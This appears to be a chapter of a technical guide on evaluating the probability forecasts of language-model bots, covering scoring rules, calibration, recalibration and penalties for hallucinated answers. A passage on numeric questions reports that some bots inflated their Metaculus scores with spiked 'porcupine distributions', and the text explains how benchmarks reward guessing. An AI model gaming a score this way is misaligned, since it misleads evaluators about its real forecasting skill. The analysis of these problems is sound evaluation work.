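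Users rarely know their costs precisely enough to justify calculating the cost only at 15%, and a forecast that works at exactly 15% may be poor at 12%. Buja and colleagues therefore recommend spreading the weight over the plausible range. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does the same for models that predict patients' risk, where doctors often have a rough idea of the level at which they would treat. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses beta scores to grade the confidence of AI agents at each step of a task and treats α and β as choices about costs.

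Beta scores are strictly proper whenever α and β are both positive, because every threshold then has some weight. But some weights can be too small to matter in practice. With α = 2 and β = 8, the weight near 97% is less than a billionth of its peak, so a forecaster could report 95% or 99% and get practically the same score. A beta score suits a decision with a known threshold, but it is a poor choice for a general leaderboard because it barely measures the quality of forecasts far from that threshold.

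The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A 70% forecast earns 0.919 if the event happens and 0.394 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% earns 0.707. The score is strictly proper and behaves much like the Brier score, but its weight at a threshold of 50% is nearly three times its weight at the extremes. It is therefore even more lenient on C, who averages 0.802 against D's 0.715. Prophet Arena's software can calculate it, though few evaluators use it as their main measure.

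### Rare events

When a question set mixes common and rare events, skill on the rare ones improves the average Brier score very little. Someone who always forecasts the correct base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Even perfect foresight, which scores 0, can therefore improve the expected score on the 5% event by only 0.0475.

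Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions that have even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A rare-event specialist foresees the outcome of every rare-event question and says 50% on the rest. A coin-toss specialist knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

| Forecaster | Even-odds questions | Rare-event questions | Average Brier score |
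| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Rare-event specialist | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Coin-toss specialist | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The coin-toss specialist wins easily. Paleka and colleagues say that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. Whether that is true depends on the numbers. In this example, predicting the rare events perfectly would help as much as cutting the even-odds score to 0.2025, which a calibrated forecaster could achieve by giving 72% or 28% on each question. But if the rare events were outbreaks or bank failures, most people would rather have the rare-event specialist.

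The log score narrows the gap between the two specialists but doesn't close it. If the coin-toss specialist is calibrated and gives each even-odds question either 82% or 18%, its log score is about 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the rare-event specialist. Scoring the rare events separately, or weighting them to reflect what is at stake, would address the problem more directly than changing the formula.

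The Brier score can also favor the less useful of two wrong forecasts for a rare event. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% does better than one of 0.3%, although 0.3% would be far more useful to an emergency planner. The log score gives the 0% forecast an infinite expected penalty.

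*The problem with the Brier score* concludes from examples like this that nobody should evaluate forecasts with the Brier score at all. I think that goes too far, because forecasting the true probability still gives the best expected Brier score, and the problem affects only comparisons between mistaken forecasts. But in practice forecasts being compared are usually mistaken, so a benchmark of catastrophic risks shouldn't rely on the Brier score alone.

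### Near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong

The log score has no upper limit, so one forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Language models sometimes answer 0% or 100%, so evaluators who use the log score usually clip the forecasts. With a clip at 0.001, the scoring program treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any forecast above 99.9% as 99.9%. The largest possible penalty is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9.

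A miss of that size no longer outweighs everything else, but it still counts for a lot. Over a hundred questions it adds 0.069 to the average log score, twice the gap between forecaster A, who gave every question its true probability, and forecaster B, who said 80% every time.

Clipping stops the log score from rewarding honesty at the extremes. Without a clip, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 1% chance and reports 0% has an infinite expected penalty. With a clip at 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.070, against 0.056 for the honest report. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in ten thousand gains nothing from saying so, because reports of 0%, 0.01% and 0.1% all get the same score. That is fine for questions about elections and share prices, but for nuclear accidents the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million is crucial, and the evaluator needs a much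 lower clip and a great many questions.

Turtel and colleagues clipped probabilities at 0.001 when training forecasters, and they acknowledge that this softens the penalty for overconfidence. They also assigned a fixed log score of −8 (higher is better) to answers the program couldn't read, so that garbled text would never score higher than the worst valid forecast. Leaderboards need a similar rule, or a model could improve its average by failing to answer the hard questions.

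Using the Brier score, whose worst penalty is 1, is another way to avoid the problem. Prophet Arena's team says it made the Brier score the default because it is interpretable and robust (Li, 2025, *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*). Its version also handles questions with many possible answers by averaging the squared errors over all the options, so the score depends on how many options there are. For a championship with 30 teams, giving every team the same chance scores 0.032, which would be an excellent score on a Yes/No question. Some evaluators add the squared errors instead, which gives the same forecast a score of 0.967. Readers need to know which version was used to interpret a Brier score for such questions.

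### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Scores are calculated as if the recorded resolution were correct, but sometimes it is wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket and an error rate of 1–5% in a dataset where an AI search tool decided the outcomes.

They then worked out how such errors affect the log score. Suppose that the true probabilities of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the record is wrong with probability *e* on every question. A forecaster who always reports the true probability has an expected log score of ½ + *e*. Now suppose that a more cautious forecaster never goes below some limit *t* or above 1 − *t*, and reports the true probability otherwise. The expected log score becomes

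½ + *e* − *t*(1 + 2*e*) − ln(1 − *t*).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best limit, *t* = 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), and the improvement over the honest forecaster is 2*e* − ln(1 + 2*e*). This is positive, so the cautious forecaster scores better, whenever the error rate is above zero.

At an error rate of 2%, the best limits on the forecaster's reported probabilities are 3.8% and 96.2%, but applying them improves a score of 0.52 by only 0.0008. At an error rate of 5%, the best limits are 9.1% and 90.9%, and the gain is 0.005.

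The effect is much larger when a question set contains many near-certainties. Suppose a hundred events each have a 0.1% chance, none happens, and the administrators wrongly record two as Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 0.1% every time gets a log score of 0.139. One who said 2% every time gets 0.098 and looks better, even though those forecasts were less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that label noise makes scoring rules "not strictly proper", which is true if the forecaster's job is to predict the event. The log score remains strictly proper for the recorded label. If the event has probability *p* and labels are wrong at rate *e*, the recorded label will be Yes with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, and a forecaster who reports that number gets the best expected score. At an error rate of 2%, the best forecast is 2% for an impossible event and 98% for a certain one. In the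 evenly spread example, adjusting forecasts this way gains about 0.0014, more than clamping does. The best forecast is the same under the Brier score, but the Brier penalty for a confident forecast scored against a wrong label can never exceed 1.

Evaluators should check the resolutions behind the largest log penalties before publishing a ranking. A handful of wrongly recorded outcomes can account for most of a strong forecaster's score, and they are easy to find because they are on the questions where that forecaster was most confident and apparently wrong.

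### Questions with a number as the answer

Almost a third of the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. Forecasters answer these with a probability distribution over the possible values. The continuous ranked probability score treats such a forecast as many Yes/No forecasts, such as whether the price will be below $3.90 or below $3.91, and adds up the Brier scores over all these cut-offs. The score is in the question's own units, here dollars. For a forecaster who names a single price with certainty, it equals the distance between that price and the answer. If the answer is $4.10, a forecaster who was certain of $4.05 scores $0.05 and one who was certain of $3.50 scores $0.60, and lower scores are better.

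Applying the log score to a distribution is riskier, because the score depends on the height of the curve at the correct value. If the answer must be a whole number, a forecaster can squeeze the probability for "exactly 40" into a band a tenth as wide. This makes the curve there ten times as high and improves the log score by ln 10, or about 2.3, although the forecaster knows nothing more. Gneiting and Raftery describe this happening in a 2005 machine-learning competition.

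Metaculus encountered the same trick two decades later. Some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, producing a "porcupine distribution" of spikes that inflated their scores. Only bots could do this easily, because they submit their curves through software, while humans have to shape theirs by clicking on a screen. Metaculus responded by converting the affected questions to a fixed list of possible answers. One question, on Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries, ended up with 152 options. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts.

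### Which score for which use

| Use | Suitable score | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General leaderboard of Yes/No questions | Brier score | Gives little credit for skill on rare events |
| Headline figure for general readers | Brier Index, calculated after averaging | Rewards exaggeration when there are few questions |
| Users who act on very small chances, or only when nearly certain | Log score, with a clip announced in advance | One miss can decide the ranking |
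| A decision whose costs are roughly known | Beta score centred on the threshold | Hardly measures forecasts far from the threshold |
| Questions whose recorded outcomes may be wrong | Brier score | Check the records behind the worst misses |
| Questions with a number as the answer | Continuous ranked probability score | Totals depend on the units, so questions need a common scale |
| Numeric questions on a log scale | Log score over a fixed list of answers | Spiked distributions, if the answers are left continuous |
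| Checking the evaluation for mistakes | Accuracy | Compare it with always choosing the more common answer |

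## Checking calibration and the ability to tell events apart

A forecaster can get a poor Brier or log score because it attaches the wrong probabilities to its judgements, such as 25% to events that happen 10% of the time, or because it can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. A simple formula can often correct the probabilities, but telling events apart better requires better information or a better model.

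### Drawing a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an evaluator sorts the resolved forecasts into bins by stated probability, usually ten, each 10 percentage points wide. For each non-empty bin, the evaluator calculates the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved Yes. Each bin becomes a point on a graph, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

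Suppose a bot called G has forecast 200 questions and only ever answers 25%, 50% or 75%.

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved Yes | Observed share | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 15 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | none |
| 75% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. For G it is (100 × 0.15 + 40 × 0 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, and Turtel and colleagues both calculate it this way with ten equal bins. The error doesn't show whether the forecasts were too bold or too cautious, so an evaluator also needs the curve.

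Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to a hundred events, of which nine happen, and 9% to another hundred, of which one happens. Both groups fall into the lowest bin, where the average forecast and the observed share are both 5%, so the bin's calibration error is zero. Yet the forecaster gave the lower probability to the group with more events, which would mislead anyone who acts on small chances. Evaluators should use narrower bins at the bottom of the scale when a benchmark has many rare events.

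### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average *squared* gap between forecast and observed share, so it is smaller than the expected calibration error. Separation is the average squared distance between each group's observed share and the overall share of Yes, *b*. Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which depends only on the questions. Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", although lower is better.

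For G, 80% of forecasts are 15 points off, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.018. Of the 200 questions, 84 (42%) resolved Yes, so the uncertainty is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. The three groups' observed shares of 10%, 50% and 90% are mostly far from 42%, which gives a separation of 0.122. The Brier score is therefore 0.018 − 0.122 + 0.244 = 0.14.

The same split explains the scores of forecasters A, B, C and D, who were each 80% accurate on the same hundred questions.

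| Forecaster | Calibration error | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (90% or 70%) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| B (always 80%) | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| C (always 99%) | 0.036 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| D (always 51%) | 0.084 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.244 |

A is the only one that separates the safer questions from the riskier ones. C and D lose ground entirely through calibration error.

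The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score when all the forecasts in each bin are the same, and only approximately otherwise.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses an older, two-part version of this split, which it traces to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972). This version combines uncertainty and separation into refinement, the best Brier score possible if you keep the forecaster's groups but change the probability given to each. G's refinement is 0.122, so the other 0.018 of its 0.14 score is error that better probabilities for the same groups would remove. The paper shows that every proper score splits in the same way.

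Foster and Hart also prove that when an evaluator scores forecasts by the costs of a decision, the calibration error equals what they call regret, the loss from taking the forecasts literally. Suppose G's 25% forecasts were about storms at the boatyard, and the owner takes the boats out of the water whenever the forecast is above 15%. The boats come out on all hundred days, at 15,000 dollars a time, for a total of 1.5 million dollars. Storms came on only ten of those days, so leaving the boats in the water would have cost 1 million. The owner lost 500,000 dollars by taking the forecasts literally.

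On real forecasts, poor separation can matter far more than poor calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without news or search. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, a separation of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect recalibration would only have lowered the score to 0.181. The model separated events better (0.048) on questions that resolved before 2025, but its training data may have contained some of those answers.

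### Good calibration without useful forecasts

A forecaster can, like B, have perfect calibration and no separation. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which improving the forecasts makes calibration worse. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, one becomes Pope, and forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being elected. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%, which is perfectly calibrated because one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. So 20% of the front-runners are elected, and none of the others are. The second forecaster's expected calibration error is about 0.01, compared with zero for the first.

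The forecaster who picked out the front-runners has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. In Murphy's decomposition, separation lowers that forecaster's score by 0.0019 and calibration error raises it by 0.0005.

Part of the trouble is that all hundred questions are about a single event, the conclave. Giving five people 10% each implies a 50% chance that one of them wins. In any one conclave, the observed share of winners among the five can only be 0% or 20%, so the 10% forecasts can't look calibrated. Over many conclaves, they would be calibrated if a front-runner won half of them. The Brier score also depends on luck here. If an outsider had won, the discerning forecaster would have scored 0.0104, worse than the forecaster who gave everyone 1%. If a front-runner and an outsider are equally likely to win, the discerning forecaster's expected score is 0.0095, which is still better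 than the other forecaster's.

Calibration doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart recount a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who showed that a program can generate forecasts guaranteed to become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. An evaluator who rewarded only calibration could not tell such a program from an expert.

### How much calibration error comes from chance

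Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has some calibration error in a finite sample. Suppose it answers 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins. In a bin of ten questions with a 45% chance, four or five should resolve Yes, but three or six often will, and either result is 15 percentage points off the diagonal. Expected calibration error ignores the sign of these gaps, so those above and below the diagonal don't cancel. On average, it is about 0.10 with 100 questions, 0.03 with 1,000, and 0.01 with 10,000.

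G is probably miscalibrated. Its calibration error is 0.12, and with 200 questions in three bins, chance alone would typically produce an error of about 0.04. An error of 0.12 would be unremarkable for a forecaster with 100 questions in ten bins.

Small samples also distort Murphy's split. For the perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 questions, the squared calibration error averages 0.017 instead of zero. The total Brier score doesn't change, so the estimate of separation rises by nearly the same amount. The forecaster therefore looks worse calibrated and better at telling events apart than it is.

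Using fewer bins reduces this problem. With five bins of 20 questions, the same forecaster's error falls from about 0.10 to 0.07. But more errors cancel out within wider bins and go undetected. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimises the overall bias grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias is negligible with few bins relative to the number of questions.

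Another method is to measure calibration on questions that weren't used to draw the curve. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction from one set of forecasts and tests how much it helps on another. If the forecaster was already calibrated, the correction is only noise and doesn't help.

The most practical way to check whether chance could explain a calibration error is a simulation. The evaluator assumes that every stated probability is correct, draws a random outcome for each question from those probabilities and calculates the calibration error. A thousand repetitions show the range of errors chance would produce. If the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The simulation assumes that the questions are independent. Related questions, such as the hundred about the conclave, can produce much larger errors by chance.

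### Recognising hedging and overconfidence

G is hedging, meaning that its forecasts are closer to 50% than its record supports. On its calibration curve, the 25% forecasts are below the diagonal and the 75% forecasts are above it, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal. For example, its 10% forecasts might come true 25% of the time and its 90% forecasts only 75% of the time. If the whole curve is below the diagonal, the forecaster gives Yes too high a probability throughout.

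Some studies draw a different curve, which covers only the answer the forecaster considered most likely. A hedging forecaster's points are all above the diagonal there, because those answers turn out to be correct more often than it predicts. Readers need to know which kind of curve a paper uses before interpreting it.

A narrow range of forecasts can come from limited knowledge as well as from hedging. B gives 80% to every question because it can't tell them apart, and that forecast is right for what it knows. In one early Metaculus comparison, human professionals often went below 2% or above 90%, while bots stayed closer to 50%. The bots may have been hedging, or they may have known less. The calibration curve can distinguish the two, since a bot that only knows less will still be on the diagonal.

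A method called Platt scaling turns the shape of the curve into two numbers. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and adjusts each forecast by the rule

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The evaluator chooses the intercept *a* and the slope *b* that give the best log score on a set of resolved questions. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which means the original forecasts were too cautious, while a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%, which means they were overconfident. A negative intercept lowers every forecast, which corrects for overestimating the chance of Yes.

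The best fit for G has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so a forecast of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, becomes odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. A forecast of 75% becomes 90%, and a forecast of 50% does not change. The adjusted forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, and the Brier score falls from 0.14 to 0.122.

Recalibration would also improve C and D by moving every forecast to 80%, but that would only make them match B. No recalibration formula could make them match A, because their forecasts don't distinguish the fifty safer questions from the rest.

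Averaging can cause hedging even when each forecast is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two analysts each find a separate clue that triples the odds. Each correctly says 75%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 75%. Peng and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of calibrated forecasts can need recalibration. Many bots average several runs, so they can have this problem. But if all the runs found the same clue, 75% is right and raising it to 90% would be a mistake.

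### What recalibration has gained

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from its tournaments in the first two quarters of 2025, which improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on Yes/No questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The Yes/No gain is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best language models on ForecastBench in March 2026, although the questions were different.

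*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a search agent several times on each question and has a supervising agent resolve the disagreements. The system then multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by a fixed √3 (about 1.73), which moves 60% to 67% and 90% to 98%. In a backtest on ForecastBench, this last step brought the system's performance level with that of superforecasters.

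A slope that suits one system can make another's forecasts worse, even on the same benchmark. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search, on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted the correction to his own agent's forecasts. When the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, the gains on the Brier Index were small, at 1.5 points without market prices in the prompt and 0.7 points with them. There was no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Murphy says the market price already gives the model a good starting estimate, so less correction is needed.

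Evaluators can overstate these gains if they fit the slope and intercept on the same questions they score. With 100 questions, fitting two numbers improves the average log score on those questions by about 0.01 even if the forecaster was already perfectly calibrated. On new questions, the same adjustment makes the score about 0.01 worse. The safest procedure is to fit on earlier questions and test on later ones. Holding out random questions is weaker when several questions depend on the same event, because answers in the fitting set then give information about answers in the test set.

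A fair comparison also applies the same corrections to both sides. In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported that their system beat the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Before Platt scaling, which adjusts forecasts to improve calibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The crowd's forecasts weren't adjusted this way, so the comparison doesn't show that the system's forecasts contained more information than the crowd's.

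### Capping extreme forecasts

Many bot builders also cap their bots' forecasts at a minimum and a maximum. Kevin Murphy's agent keeps its forecasts between 2% and 98%, or between 5% and 95% when it runs out of time before submitting an answer. Capping pushes forecasts in the opposite direction from a slope above 1, but a bot can sensibly use both. The slope corrects general hedging, and the cap limits the damage from occasional mistakes, such as misreading the units in a question or relying on an outdated article.

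Whether a cap helps depends on how often the bot's confident forecasts are wrong. Suppose a bot gives 0.1% to a large number of events and a cap raises these forecasts to 2%. Under the log score, the cap worsens the score by about 0.019 on each event that doesn't happen and improves it by about 3.0 on each one that does. The cap therefore helps overall if more than about one in 160 of these events happens, which is more than six times as often as the bot predicted. Under the Brier score, it helps if more than about one in 95 happens.

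Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers who entered the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, 47% of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the bottom half. Capping was the surveyed practice most strongly linked to winners' scores. But careful developers may be more likely to cap their forecasts, so the link doesn't prove that capping raised their scores.

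### Ranking, information and noise

The AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a forecaster ranks events. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes than to a randomly chosen one that resolved No, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

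G's AUC is 0.88, A's is 0.66, and B, C and D all score 0.5. Platt scaling with a positive slope changes the forecast probabilities but not their order, so G's AUC stays at 0.88. A forecaster with a high AUC and a poor Brier score therefore probably needs recalibrating, while one with a low AUC probably needs better evidence.

The AUC doesn't reflect the size of the forecasts, so users can't rely on it to decide whether to act on one. It can also overstate a forecaster's skill when questions have different base rates. Suppose 100 questions have a 5% base rate and another 100 have a 50% base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rates gets an AUC of about 0.78, even though they can't distinguish between questions within either group.

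The bias-information-noise model, which Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers published in 2021, divides forecasting errors by their cause. It assumes that a hidden quantity determines each event, which happens if the quantity is above zero, and that each forecaster receives an imperfect signal about that quantity. The model has three parts:

- Bias is how far the forecaster's signals are too high or too low on average.
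- Information is how strongly the signals vary with the hidden quantity, on a scale from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete knowledge.
- Noise is variation in the signals that has nothing to do with the outcome.

A statistical program estimates all three from the forecasts and outcomes, then calculates how much each contributes to the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores.

Murphy's split doesn't separate random noise from consistent bias. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance, and a bot randomly gives 60% to half of them and 80% to the rest. Events in both groups happen 70% of the time, so the calibration curve is flat and the calibration error is 0.01. The bot looks overconfident even though it has no general tendency to exaggerate, and averaging a few runs on each question would remove most of the error.

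Real bots have a good deal of this noise. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 on one ForecastBench set, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Yuan, Alur and colleagues improved their forecaster from 0.1517 to 0.1417 by averaging ten runs. Averaging only reduces errors that differ between runs, so a misleading article that every run finds still distorts the result.

The estimates of bias, information and noise depend on the model's assumption that the signals are normally distributed. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, the improvements the model implied differed from the observed ones by about one to two percent of the original Brier score. The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding what to fix than for ranking forecasters.

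### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

The 2026 measurements don't show a single fault that all models share. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested agents built on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on all 104 matches. All four were underconfident, as favourites won more often than the agents had forecast. The expected calibration errors were 0.068 for Gemini, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for ChatGPT and 0.116 for Claude. Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score.

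These gaps are weak evidence of a difference between the agents. If the forecasts fell into five bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still show a calibration error of about 0.08 over 104 matches. Favourites did better in this World Cup than the betting odds implied, and the four agents mostly picked the same teams, so their shared underconfidence may reflect one unusual tournament. *LLM-SoccerArena*, which averaged the forecasts of seven model versions before drawing its curves, found no consistent bias in either direction. Averaging could have hidden opposite errors in individual models.

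*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Li et al., 2026) found that all six models it tested were overconfident when they forecast dates or answered Yes/No questions about future research. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated, and most of the others were overconfident. On the Yes/No questions, GPT-4o leaned towards No and GPT-5.4 towards Yes, so each model would need a different intercept. The paper cites a 2025 study by Lukas Nel that found similar overconfidence in frontier models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

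The largest error in these studies comes from a model forecasting its own success. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then let it try. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%, and its expected calibration error was 0.513.

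| Forecast | Conjectures | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Murphy's split, calculated from these bands, gives a calibration error of about 0.27, a separation of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.09. Nearly all of the excess is calibration error. The AUC was 0.714, so the model ranked the conjectures much better than chance even though its probabilities were far too high. A mathematician who could make only 26 attempts would have found six of the nine solvable conjectures by choosing those to which the model gave at least 70%. But perfect recalibration would only lower the Brier score to about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for giving every conjecture the same 10% chance. Nine successes are also too few to estimate the right correction very precisely.

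## Scoring advice that can be hedged or withheld

The model that attempted 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis solved nine. A mathematician would have had far less to read if it had declined most of the others. A forecaster facing a Yes/No question never needs to decline, because it can report the base rate when it knows nothing else, but an adviser asked for a name, a date or a proof has to choose one of many possible answers or give none. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to score "I don't know" and answers that begin "I think".

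### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and none from abstaining, so answering gives it the higher expected score however small *p* is. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing earns about ten points and produces about 3,640 false birthdays.

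Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why chatbots still confidently state falsehoods, which AI researchers call hallucination. In their account, the errors begin when a model first learns to imitate text, because some facts appear only once in that text and can't be inferred from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but developers choose models and methods partly by their benchmark scores, and the benchmarks reward guessing.

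"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer that contains falsehoods. When a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", guessing can only raise the expected score. The paper's explanation of hallucination also requires developers to care enough about these scores for them to influence training, which is plausible but harder to measure.

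### A stated confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target *t* in the question itself. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

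points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
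| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The target works like the boatyard owner's 15% threshold for hauling the boats out. If the evaluator rescales the points so that a wrong answer loses *t*, withholding a right answer loses 1 − *t*, just as missing a storm does.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule before they start, whereas earlier work on hallucination mostly applied the penalty afterwards without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues think that announcing it matters. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every penalty level by adjusting how often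 it answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, calls such questions "open rubric" and describes the same rule differently. The evaluator gives partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. With a 75% target, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. The incentives are identical, and this version is easier to explain.

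### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released to test what models know. The goal is for a model to answer as many questions correctly as possible while giving few incorrect answers. SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, but many developers report only accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article published with the first paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

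| Points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Penalty 1 (50% target) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Penalty 3 (75% target) | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Penalty 9 (90% target) | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The order reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2/49 of a point, equivalent to a confidence target of about 4%. So o4-mini is the better adviser only for someone who would act on an answer with less than about a 4% chance of being right.

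The table also shows that neither model did well. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was wrong 54% of the time, and a program that always abstained would have scored higher at every penalty above about 0.85. The comparison is slightly unfair to both models because nobody told them about a penalty.

Telling models how they will be scored also changes their accuracy. According to the *Nature* paper, the newer model becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the question states the scoring. Without that information, it is two points less accurate because it withholds guesses, some of which would have been right.

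### Benchmarks that charge for errors

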